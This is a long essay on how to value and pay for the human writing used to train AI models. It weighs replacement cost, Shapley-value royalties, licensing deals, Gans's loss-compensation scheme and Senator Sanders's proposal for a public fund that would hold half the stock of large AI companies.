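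EFF makes a good case against requiring developers to match billions of pages to copyright registrations, but its argument doesn't apply to a simpler duty to publish the addresses of the pages and the titles of the books and datasets they used. Writers could then search the list for their own work, which they can recognise much more easily than a developer can. The Allen Institute for AI already publishes the training data for its open models. The companies and famous authors in the New York cases are able to sue, but the forum baker may not be able to.

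The bill stalled in 2025 and was before a California Senate committee in June 2026. A legislator considering a similar bill elsewhere could keep the disclosure requirement and drop the duty to check registrations.

### Lawful use and fair treatment

Even a clear ruling for OpenAI wouldn't show that it had treated writers fairly. As the Justice Department stresses in its filing, US copyright exists mainly to benefit the public, and rewarding authors is a means to that end. A judge applying the four factors asks whether the public gains from allowing the copying. That is a separate question from whether a company ought to have asked first or should share its profits. Joshua Gans, an economist whom OpenAI quotes in support of fair use, has also proposed a scheme for compensating copyright holders.

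Werdmuller accuses AI companies of "strip-mining culture" by taking work from people with few resources and using it to enrich some of the most powerful people in the world. The usual reply is that writers who publish something let others learn from it, and that the forum baker still has her post. She has probably lost very little. The loss is more serious for someone who ran a recipe site on advertising income and now gets fewer visitors because people ask a chatbot instead. Both might still object to a stranger making money from something they wrote to help other bakers, even if they had lost nothing. Their objection is stronger if they had asked for their pages not to be crawled and the developer ignored them.

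But a general right to refuse wouldn't protect all of these people equally. The *New York Times* has lawyers, registered copyrights and millions of articles, so a developer would have to negotiate with it. The forum baker never registered her post, so in the US she would have to register it before she could sue. Because she hadn't registered it before the copying, she could claim only her actual losses or the developer's profits from the post, which might be a few cents. If she refused, a developer could leave out her post and the model would explain gluten just as well.

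The government uses this imbalance to argue for fair use, saying that licence fees would mostly go to old media companies and that only the largest developers could afford them. But its own position would also leave an imbalance, because it says publishers could still sell developers access to current or paywalled material even if training is fair use. Under either rule, then, big publishers would have something to sell, and the baker would have nothing that a developer needs to buy from her alone.

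She would have more bargaining power as part of a group. Screenwriters got their right to notice through their union's contract, and GEMA could sue over nine songs because it represents a whole profession. Werdmuller recommends that more creative workers join unions, and supports tools such as Really Simple Licensing, a standard for publishing website terms that crawlers can read. No comparable organisation represents people who once answered questions on forums, and many of them would be impossible to find. A law could make developers honour refusals without identifying these people, but paying them would require finding them and deciding what their posts were worth.

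## Putting a price on the writing in the training data

The woman who explained gluten on a baking forum may have written 150 words. How much a developer owes her for them, if anything, depends on how we measure their value. People who argue about this use at least four measures, often without saying which.

The table applies all four to her post and to a 70,000-word novel. The replacement costs use rates chosen by Kandpal and Raffel (2025) in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. The novel's market price comes from a 2024 deal by the publisher HarperCollins, one of 73 deals listed by Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*.

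| Measure | What it asks | The forum post | The novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | What would it cost to pay someone to write this again? | 32 cents | $150 |
| Marginal value | How much worse would the model be without it, if everything else stayed? | Probably no worse | Probably no worse, except at imitating the novelist |
| Market price | What do developers pay for text like this? | Nothing to her, though her forum may get paid | $2,500 |
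| Lost income | How much less does the writer earn because of the model? | Nothing | Anything from nothing to most of her income |

A novelist's lawyer and a developer's lawyer could therefore give honest figures for the same book that differ by thousands of dollars.

### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write as much text as each model was trained on. They ignored the quality of the text, because most developers disclose only the size of their training data. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They chose both figures to keep the estimate low. At that speed, a novelist would finish a book in 39 hours. Kandpal and Raffel note that their own paper would have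 taken about two hours, but actually took considerably longer.

Even so, they put the cost of the text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, which covers hardware, energy and, for some models, staff pay. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which is well above that range. The ratio also rises whenever training gets cheaper, even if the amount of text stays the same, and DeepSeek was known for training cheaply.

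The same method works for *Olmo 3*, whose developers publish their token count. A token is about three quarters of a word, and 30 words a minute is 1,800 an hour:

5.93 trillion tokens × 0.75 ÷ 1,800 × $3.85 ≈ $9.5 billion

That is about 2.5 billion hours of typing, or a year's full-time work for 1.2 million people.

The true cost could be far higher. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. At that price, 80 cents a word, the *Olmo 3* corpus would cost about $3.6 trillion. Some of the text, such as product reviews, doesn't need expert writers, so a realistic figure probably lies between the two estimates. But the higher one is nearly 400 times the lower, which makes the range too wide to use as a basis for payment.

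Other parts of the method raise the estimate. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the price of an equally useful dataset, but they calculate the price of an equally large one. They cite research showing that developers can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. A developer that had to pay by the word might commission a quarter as much text and repeat it, which would reduce the estimate from $9.5 billion to about $2.4 billion. The *Olmo 3* team already included some pages up to seven times, and a developer would need to pay a writer for each of those pages only once.

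Synthetic text is a bigger problem for newer models. The main *K2-Horizon* corpus has 22 trillion tokens, which the method prices at $35 billion. About $16 billion of that would pay people for text that other models wrote.

Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the yearly revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of them, and more than the entire revenue of three. They conclude that only the richest companies could pay in advance, and suggest royalties based on what a model earns instead.

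### From cost to value

Kandpal and Raffel argue that paying writers *should* be the most expensive part of building a model. Their estimate alone doesn't establish this, because a user may owe much more or much less for something than it cost to make.

Much of the writing has already been paid for. Newspapers paid their reporters, universities paid the academics who wrote the papers, and readers bought the novels. Pricing the writing at replacement cost would mean paying for that labour a second time. A second payment can be reasonable, since musicians get one when a film uses their song, but the film's producers pay for the use of the song, not the cost of recording it again.

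The first thing people got for publishing on the open web often wasn't money. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe an old exchange in which platforms gave creators and publishers traffic and acknowledgement in return for their work. They think this exchange has broken down, most acutely in generative AI. If they are right, a recipe site's loss should be measured by its missing visitors, not by the hours its owner spent typing the recipes.

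Training a model on a text also leaves the text available to everyone else. An insurer pays to replace the books in a library that burns down because they are gone, but training leaves the books in place. ArtsJournal's *ai and artists and rights* (2025) quotes a general version of this argument, that ideas are "non-rivalrous" and that restricting their use therefore always causes some loss to society and needs a strong justification.

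The usual justification for payment is that people will write less without it. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) likewise describes the economic purpose of copyright as encouraging future work, not insuring the income from existing work. On that view, paying for a forum post from 2008 achieves little, because the post already exists and its writer never expected money, but paying novelists and reporters may achieve a lot if they would otherwise stop writing. Training doesn't use up the text, which is a good objection to pricing it at replacement cost but doesn't rule out every claim to payment.

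Finally, writing that took a lot of work can be worth very little. *Olmo 3* discarded most of the web archive it started from, including many pages that people had worked hard on. Conversely, a programmer's two-line answer on a help site may have taken her a minute and saved thousands of people an afternoon each.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss a harder case, in which the value is easy to trace but nobody owes anything. An engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's software much faster, and gets a raise. Hardly anyone would say she owes the blogger a share. A language model developer differs from her in ways that may matter, since it copies the post and sells the result to millions of people. But then the debt comes from the copying or the competition, not from the benefit alone.

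The estimate does support the more modest conclusion that AI companies could not have written these corpora themselves for anything close to what they paid, and that the free text therefore helped them enormously.

### Dividing ten dollars among three writers

Marginal value avoids these problems by measuring what a text adds to the model, but when two people have written the same thing, it gives neither of them credit. Suppose a model earns $10 by using two facts. Writers A and B both supplied the first, worth $6, and C supplied the second, worth $4.

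If A's page disappears, the model still has the fact from B and still earns $10, so A's marginal value is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. Removing C's page reduces the model's earnings by $4. This method therefore gives C $4 and leaves the other $6 unassigned, although A and B both supplied the more valuable fact.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by treating the writers as if they arrived one at a time. Each writer gets the value she adds on arrival. Since that value depends on who came before her, her final share is the average over every possible order.

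| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $6 | $0 | $4 |
| A, C, B | $6 | $0 | $4 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $6 | $4 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $6 | $4 |
| C, A, B | $6 | $0 | $4 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $6 | $4 |
| Average | $3 | $3 | $4 |

In symbols, writer *i*'s Shapley value is

φ(*i*) = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of writers who arrived before her, and *v*(*S*) is what the model is worth with only their text. The shares always add up to the total. Writers who contribute the same get the same, and someone who adds nothing in any order gets nothing.

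The rule ignores who wrote first. If B copied the fact from A's page, B still gets $3. If B then reposts it under eight more names, there are ten pages with the fact, each worth 60 cents, so B collects $5.40 and A gets 60 cents. Anyone running a payment scheme would have to find the copies and treat them as one source before calculating payments.

Honest repetition also shrinks each share. If 200 bakers had independently explained the first fact, each would get 3 cents.

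### Royalties from Shapley values

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed paying copyright owners this way. In their scheme, *v*(*S*) is log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model trained only on the text of the owners in *S* would produce the output. An owner's royalty share is her Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero. If a user pays a dollar for an output and an owner's share is 0.2, she gets 20 cents, less whatever the developer keeps to cover its own costs.

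To test this on language, Wang and colleagues pretrained a small model on general web pages, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of five collections, each representing one owner. For a passage from a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts got the highest value, and full medical papers also got a high one. Wikipedia got a small positive value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative one. The ranking is sensible, but the researchers had no independent measure of the right shares to check it against. They treated the general web pages as a free starting point, so a baker whose forum post was among them would not have been eligible for a royalty.

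In a similar test with four famous painters, each got a nearly equal share when the requested picture had nothing to do with any of them. Wang and colleagues take this as a good sign, because no painter gets an undeserved advantage. But shares always add up to one, so the painters would split the whole royalty for a picture they had contributed almost nothing to. A fair scheme would also have to reduce the total when the owners' joint contribution is small.

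The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. An exact calculation needs a separately trained model for every combination of owners, which means 32 models for five owners and more than a million for twenty. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and concede that payments for very small sources would be tiny and partly random. They suggest calculating shares for a sample of outputs and using those shares to divide the total revenue.

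Other researchers have found shortcuts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 random orders for adding the sources, so twenty sources require at most about 1,280 combinations, which it tests on small stand-in models. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training one model per source and using those models to estimate the combinations. This method applies to post-training and still requires scoring every combination.

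Faster computing wouldn't make the individual payments larger. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of owners *n* grows, one owner's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*) ÷ *n*. Going from a thousand owners to a million cuts it about 500-fold. An owner gets more if she has more data, or if her data differs from everyone else's in a way that helps the model. The proof assumes that performance depends on the mix of data, not the amount, which isn't true of language models, so the exact rate may not apply to them. The general pattern probably does, and it favours a publisher with a large, unusual archive over millions of people who each wrote a few ordinary pages.

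### What developers have paid

Most of the prices in actual deals are secret, so the deals don't settle what text is worth. Jia and colleagues found no public amount for 57 of the 73 deals they listed. Their list has eleven entries for 2025, including Amazon's agreement with the *New York Times* and the French company Mistral's with the news agency Agence France-Presse, but gives no price for any of them. It includes no deals from 2026. The prices it does give are from 2023 and 2024, and these are some of the main ones for text and images.

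| Seller | Buyer | Price | Revenue share with creators on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years | No |
| Taylor & Francis | Undisclosed | $65 million | No |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year | No |
| Wiley | A large technology company | $44 million | No |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, separately | $25–50 million each | No |
| HarperCollins | Undisclosed | $2,500 a book | Yes |

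The published amounts add up to $677.3 million, about 7% of what Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for the *Olmo 3* corpus alone. The total is rough because it combines one year of Reddit's payments with five years of News Corp's. It also leaves out private deals, and four of the 73 entries are lawsuits rather than agreements.

Most of the money went to companies that own or host large collections. Only six of the 73 entries mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and none of the six is from 2025. Reddit reported $203 million in data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties for creators round to zero.

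That is accurate for Reddit's users but may overstate the case for journalists, who earned salaries for the articles their employers sold. Contracts with secret terms may also include payments to writers. Still, a company that sells a licence has no automatic reason to pass the money on. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright* (2025), warns photographers not to mistake Getty Images' lawsuits for their own cause, writing that Getty "just wants to get paid for the training run".

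These prices depend on bargaining power as well as usefulness. Jia and colleagues worry that sellers will keep undercutting each other when many people can supply the same material, because a buyer can choose whoever asks for the least.

They propose that contributors form "data unions" around particular tasks. Small test models would estimate how much a union's pooled data improves performance, and members would divide the payment, perhaps by Shapley values. This could work for people with rare material, such as speakers of a language with little text online. It would be harder for a union of bakers, because a developer could get data from the many bakers who hadn't joined.

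### Paying for proven losses

In "Permission to Learn", an essay published on 28 October 2026, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans proposes basing payment on lost income. Brinsa (2026) describes and criticises the proposal in *Involuntary Credit*. Under Gans's plan, developers could train on anything without asking, and creators couldn't refuse. Once a model was in use, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover their lost profits. For copies made in training, they could no longer claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums per work that courts can award without proof of loss.

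The proposal rests on an economic model in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024). The paper assumes that developers can't negotiate with every copyright owner in advance, because there are too many works and nobody knows yet which ones an AI model will harm. The harm comes from "leakage", meaning that some people can get a work, or an imitation of it, from the AI model instead of buying it.

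Suppose a book has 1,000 possible readers, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $40. The writer does best by charging $20, which half of them will pay, and earns $10,000. Now suppose readers have a 30% chance of getting the same thing from a chatbot they already use. The most each would pay for the book falls by 30%, so the best price falls to $14 and the writer earns $7,000. Under Gans's scheme the developer would owe her the $3,000 difference, as long as the threshold was lower than that.

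In the model, this arrangement can do better than both full copyright and no copyright. The developer gets all the text, which makes its product better, and writers keep their reason to write because the developer compensates them for any serious loss. Gans describes the writers as "effectively insured" in a shorter piece, *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* He would keep ordinary copyright for small models that rely on a few identifiable works, since the two sides can negotiate in those cases.

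Brinsa's main objection is that the writer has to pay for the proof. A novelist whose income has fallen needs an expert to show that a chatbot caused the loss, and she now has less money to pay for one. If an expert costs $20,000, a writer who has lost $3,000 won't make a claim. Gans's model doesn't require an expert because it assumes that everyone learns the size of each writer's loss after the launch. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect, and that a threshold, which keeps administrative costs down, would leave some losses uncompensated.

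If most valid claims are too expensive to bring, the scheme is not only unfair but also ineffective. Writers won't expect to be paid, so it won't encourage them to keep writing, and leaks won't cost developers money, so it won't discourage them from letting their models leak. The scheme would also remove the threat of statutory damages, which helped produce the Anthropic settlement.

Courts could rule at any time that training is fair use, but compensation would need a new law. Brinsa points out that if the ruling came without the law, writers would lose their claim over training and get nothing in return.

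Even a writer who could afford an expert would have to decide which lost sales count, as judges must when they consider market dilution. Gans compares a writer's income with what she would have earned if the AI had never existed. Suppose a romance novelist's income falls from $30,000 to $20,000 because readers switch to machine-written romances. By his measure she has lost $10,000. But a model trained on everything except her books would probably have taken the same readers, and by that comparison she has lost nothing. Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Christopher Yoo, who argues that a causal link between training and lost demand isn't enough to decide the question of market harm in fair use. Lawmakers who adopted Gans's idea would have to choose between the two comparisons.

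A legislature could reduce the cost of proof by making developers open their records, letting writers claim as a group, or having the losing side pay for the experts. Other proposals avoid individual proof. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* takes nearly the opposite approach to Gans and would give creators an exclusive right to license their work for AI training. This would restore their power to refuse, but also the problem of negotiating with millions of people.

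The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* suggests a fund modelled on Australia's Public Lending Right, which pays authors and publishers for sales they lose because libraries lend their books. AI companies would pay for a permit to operate in the Australian market, and the fund would pay creators separately, so nobody would need to know what was in a particular dataset. An author would get a payment based on a formula, without having to prove that a certain reader had asked a chatbot instead of buying her book. The payment would be less accurate than a successful claim for lost profits but much cheaper to collect.

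Contributors to Lawfare favour helping people who lose work to AI, but think copyright is a poor way to do it because it is so selective about who gets help and who pays. They mention universal basic income as an alternative. The forum baker would benefit from that, or from a public wealth fund, without anyone having to work out what her 150 words were worth.

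## Judging the public's claim to a share of AI companies

If nobody can work out what 150 words about gluten are worth, one response is to pay everybody. On this view the training corpus belongs to the public, much as oil under state land does, and the public should own part of the companies that profit from it. This avoids most of the problems of tracing and pricing individual contributions. But the argument holds only if people in general have a claim to what particular people wrote, and if the corpus accounts for a good part of the companies' value.

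### From collective knowledge to half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders made the best-known version of the case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* in June 2026. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Developers built their models from the work of millions of people over generations, including books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations.
2. For the most part, they took it without permission, acknowledgement or payment.
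3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
4. Accumulated human knowledge is a public resource, and far more valuable than oil.
5. The wealth that AI generates must therefore benefit humanity, not only the companies' owners.
6. The US government should take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax, and hold it in a fund for the American people.

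Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the senator quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI in support of it. The second is mostly right too, although the op-ed uses the word "stolen" before US courts have settled the fair use question. The fourth is doubtful because individual writers and publishers own most of the recent text in the corpus, and nobody owns the oldest text. The conclusion adds a number, voting rights and a group of recipients much smaller than humanity, none of which comes from the premises.

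Sanders wants the government to have voting rights so that it can block corporate decisions that hurt people, using its shares and an equal number of seats on each board. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* (2026), which defends the plan, lists this reason separately from the argument about training data. The case for voting rights would be equally strong or weak if the companies had paid for all the text they used.

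The bill that followed on 18 June fits the argument only loosely. The tax covers companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to the bill's official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company that only rents out data centres would hand over half its stock even if it had never trained a model, and a developer that had licensed every page would pay as much as one that had licensed none. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part. Seven commissioners would manage the fund, and the president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

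### A thousand dollars each

A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. With a population of about 340 million, the sum works:

$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029

It barely works, though, because payments of $1,000 would leave only about $10 billion a year for the health care, education and housing that the bill is also meant to support.

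The $7 trillion figure is uncertain. It implies that the AI businesses are together worth $14 trillion. Nine days earlier, the Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) had valued half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The bill covers many more than seven companies, which may explain some of the gap, but neither figure comes with a list of the companies it covers. The table also includes a 5% stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed.

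| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all companies covered (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Half of the top seven (Washington Examiner) | $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $368 |
| 5% of all companies covered | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone, at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |

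A bigger difficulty is that the fund would hold shares, and people need cash. Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". The fund would therefore have to sell shares to raise $350 billion a year, nearly four times what Anthropic raised in November in the largest stock market debut in history. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Unless the companies start paying dividends themselves, the fund can't pay people the full dividend for long without losing votes.

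The bill's summary cites Alaska, which has invested oil revenue since the 1970s and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion for about 740,000 people, or about $120,000 each. The AI fund would hold about $20,600 per American and pay out the same $1,000, so it would spend its wealth about six times as fast as Alaska's. Norway limits spending from its own oil fund to 3% a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI*. At that rate, even a $7 trillion AI fund would pay each American only $618 a year.

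The press release also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lose value. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But the dividend would fall with the share price, leaving families that had come to rely on it with less income.

### Smaller stakes and a different tax

AI companies have suggested funds too. The idea may therefore be less radical than it sounds, or the companies may be more calculating. The bill's summary quotes OpenAI's proposal for a "public wealth fund" that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI," though neither quotation gives a percentage.

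Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Altman has since proposed that every leading US developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's. A 5% stake in OpenAI was then worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and no other company had agreed to take part. Stakes of this size would give the public a little money and almost no control, whereas the Sanders bill aims to give it both.

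Researchers on "data dividends" have worked out a tax that follows the argument about the corpus more closely. Under it, the law presumes that a fixed share of a successful AI company's unusual profits came from shared human writing. The company can reduce the tax by showing that its model's abilities came from data it licensed. Suppose a developer has $4 billion of unusual profits and the presumed share is half, so that $2 billion is taxable. If independent auditors accept that licensed text accounts for a quarter of the model's abilities, the taxable amount falls to $1.5 billion.

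This design would charge developers for what they took without charging companies that only own data centres. It would also give developers a financial reason to reveal their training data, which writers have mostly been unable to make them do. But it depends on attribution, and attribution methods give conflicting results even when researchers have full access to small models. Measuring what a whole category of text contributes is easier than measuring one page, because a developer can retrain a small model without the category. Auditors would still have to guess how far the result holds for a model a thousand times larger. A licence from a publisher would also cut the tax even if the publisher had not shared the money with its writers.

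### Land, a river and inherited knowledge

The idea that owners of private wealth owe rent on something held in common is much older than AI. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state was "the common property of the human race", and that a farmer who improved a field owned the improvement but not the ground under it. Private ownership had shut most people out of the land, so landowners owed them a ground-rent. Paine wanted to collect it from estates when the owners died, at 10% for close heirs and more for others. Everyone would receive £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, which Paine considered a right rather than charity.

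Applied to AI, Paine's distinction implies that the developer owns what it added, such as the computing and the engineering, and owes rent on the text. But text differs from land in two ways. Paine's rent compensated people for being shut out of the land, and a developer that copies a forum doesn't shut anyone out of it. Paine could also say that everyone had an equal right to the land because nobody had made it, but people did make the corpus. If their work is the reason for the payment, the forum baker has a better claim than an American who has never published a sentence, and the argument for paying everyone equally no longer holds.

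Paine's second argument doesn't depend on land. He held that nobody could acquire much personal property without the help of society, so everyone who does owes part of it back. That applies to AI companies, but equally to supermarkets.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that a person who works on something unowned can make it his own, at least where "there is enough, and as good, left in common for others." His example is a man who drinks from a river and wrongs nobody, because others still have the whole river. Training data meets this condition more fully than water does, because copying a text uses none of it up.

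Locke's condition can still fail indirectly if training leads people to write less or to put their writing behind a login. Many site owners already block AI crawlers, so a company that starts today has less of the web open to it than OpenAI did. Locke's theory also suggests that writers should own what they made with their own labour, which is closer to copyright than to a public fund.

Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly brought the argument up to date in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). An hour's work in the United States produces roughly fifteen times as much as it did in 1870, mostly because of knowledge that earlier generations discovered and passed on. Alperovitz and Daly conclude that the rich have earned much less of their wealth than they suppose, and that society may claim back a large part of it. Their argument applies even if nothing was copied or used without consent. For example, a chemist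 who bought every textbook she learned from still inherited most of what makes her productive.

Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, thinks AI makes it possible to enclose science, software and other freely shared knowledge, as happened to common land in England. English villagers once had rights to graze animals and gather firewood on land that belonged to a local lord. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners enclosed this land, bringing it under exclusive private ownership, and many villagers ended up as factory workers.

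Williams concedes the obvious difference, that AI companies build something new and, "in a limited view," leave the existing commons untouched. His better point is that shared knowledge needs volunteers to decide what to accept, much as common land needed rules about who could graze what. He reports that machine-written submissions are overwhelming these volunteers. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with a model's help, and researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. If the volunteers give up, everyone loses their judgment about new contributions, which the old text can't replace.

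That is real harm, but it comes from how people use the models. Owners of AI shares would be no more likely to stop it, and a developer that trained only on licensed text would cause just as much. A charge that pays for moderators and reviewers would address it better than a dividend.

### All wealth, all countries

Critics of Sanders usually object that everything people make draws on earlier knowledge. The Washington Examiner accepts this and argues that it is also true of the senator's three houses, yet doesn't entitle anyone to take one. The same reasoning defeats the claim that dependence on earlier writers makes them authors. It has less force against taxation, because the public can tax a company without having written anything. Alperovitz and Daly would reply that someone with three houses does owe society something for them and can afford to pay it.

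So the objection is compatible with taxing wealth in general, but it makes singling out AI harder to justify. A defender of the bill has to name something that AI companies did and builders didn't. One candidate is the unpaid copying of particular works on an enormous scale. That justifies charging companies in some proportion to what they copied, and it would spare the data-centre landlords. Another is that AI may concentrate wealth as no earlier industry has, which could justify a special tax even on a company that had paid every writer whose work it used.

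Critics also dispute the comparison with oil. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that Norway and Alaska collected money from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The US government never owned the corpus. The Washington Examiner adds that the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the bill offers none. The bill's drafters call the measure a tax, which Congress has wide power to impose, so a court would have to decide whether a demand for half of a company is a tax.

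The writers also live all over the world. Sanders moves from the knowledge of "humanity" to payments for "the American people" without explaining the change. A newborn in Ohio would get $1,000, while a blogger in Nairobi whose writing helped train the model would get nothing. Divided among all 8.3 billion people, the same $350 billion would come to about $42 each. Defenders can say that Congress can only tax companies within its reach and has a duty to its own citizens first. Both points are fair, but neither depends on who wrote the corpus. If authorship were the reason for the dividend, part of the fund would have to go abroad.

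Reason raises a different objection, that ordinary people already benefit, since the average balance in a common type of retirement account rose 11% in a year. But AI was only one cause of that rise. Rising share prices also help people in proportion to what they have saved, so someone with no savings gets nothing.

### An owner that also regulates

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share the senator's goals. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier warn that owning shares would give the government a reason to protect the companies. They argue that if the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in value, so would the fund's stake in it, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They cite Norway, whose fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this hasn't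 made the companies greener, and Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

The bill offers some protection, since the commissioners must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, and the fund can't bail out AI companies. But they must also promote financial solvency, and every voter would know how much the yearly payment had gone up or down. A commissioner who voted to delay a dangerous but profitable model would be voting to reduce 340 million cheques. Norway is one country with an unusually large oil industry, so the comparison doesn't prove that an American fund would go the same way, but the incentive it illustrates is plausible.

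Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies to raise money and to influence the technology. They would raise money by taxing the energy that data centres use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. To influence the technology, they want governments to build public models that compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on appropriately licensed text, though they admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models. Their own objection still partly applies to the tax, because a government that relies on the revenue also gains when AI companies grow. The conflict is probably milder, since the revenue depends on energy use rather than profits or share prices, and the tax doesn't require anyone to sit on a company's board.

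### Half or a twentieth

Neither the 50% nor the 5% figure comes with a calculation. Replacement cost can't provide one, because the estimates for the *Olmo 3* corpus ranged from $9.5 billion, less than 1% of OpenAI's valuation, to $3.6 trillion, almost three times that valuation.

A more promising argument for giving the public half uses Shapley values, which divide a total by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. If all the writers count as one party and the developer as another, and neither could produce a working model without the other, then whichever joins second adds the entire value. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 50%.

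The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on which parties are counted. If chip suppliers and investors are also indispensable, there are four parties and the writers' share drops to 25%. If the corpus needs only one of four interchangeable developers, the writers' share rises to 80%, because the corpus adds the whole value unless it arrives before all four. Each developer then gets 5%. All of these figures also assume that the writers could act together and withhold everything, which they can't do because their work is scattered across billions of documents.

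Control is a better reason for a figure as high as 50%, because a shareholder with half the votes can block a decision and one with 5% usually can't. But half the stock doesn't always bring half the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders holds that share, and a trust chooses the majority of the board. The ordinary Class A shares carry nearly all the remaining votes on those matters, so if the founders kept their special share, half of the ordinary shares would give the public only about a quarter of the votes. A legislature that wants a veto over dangerous decisions could write one into law without taking any stock.

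As for the 5%, Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to government ownership because they expect favourable policies worth more than what they give up. If so, a small stake could be worse for the public than none. It would be fairer to decide what the number is for before choosing it. A payment for copying should depend on what a company copied, a tax on exceptional profits should depend on the profits, and a stake meant to provide control should be as large as that control requires.

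### What investors are paying for

We can check the claim that AI companies owe their wealth to the corpus against what the companies are worth. OpenAI, which is still private, reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its valuation in March was $852 billion.

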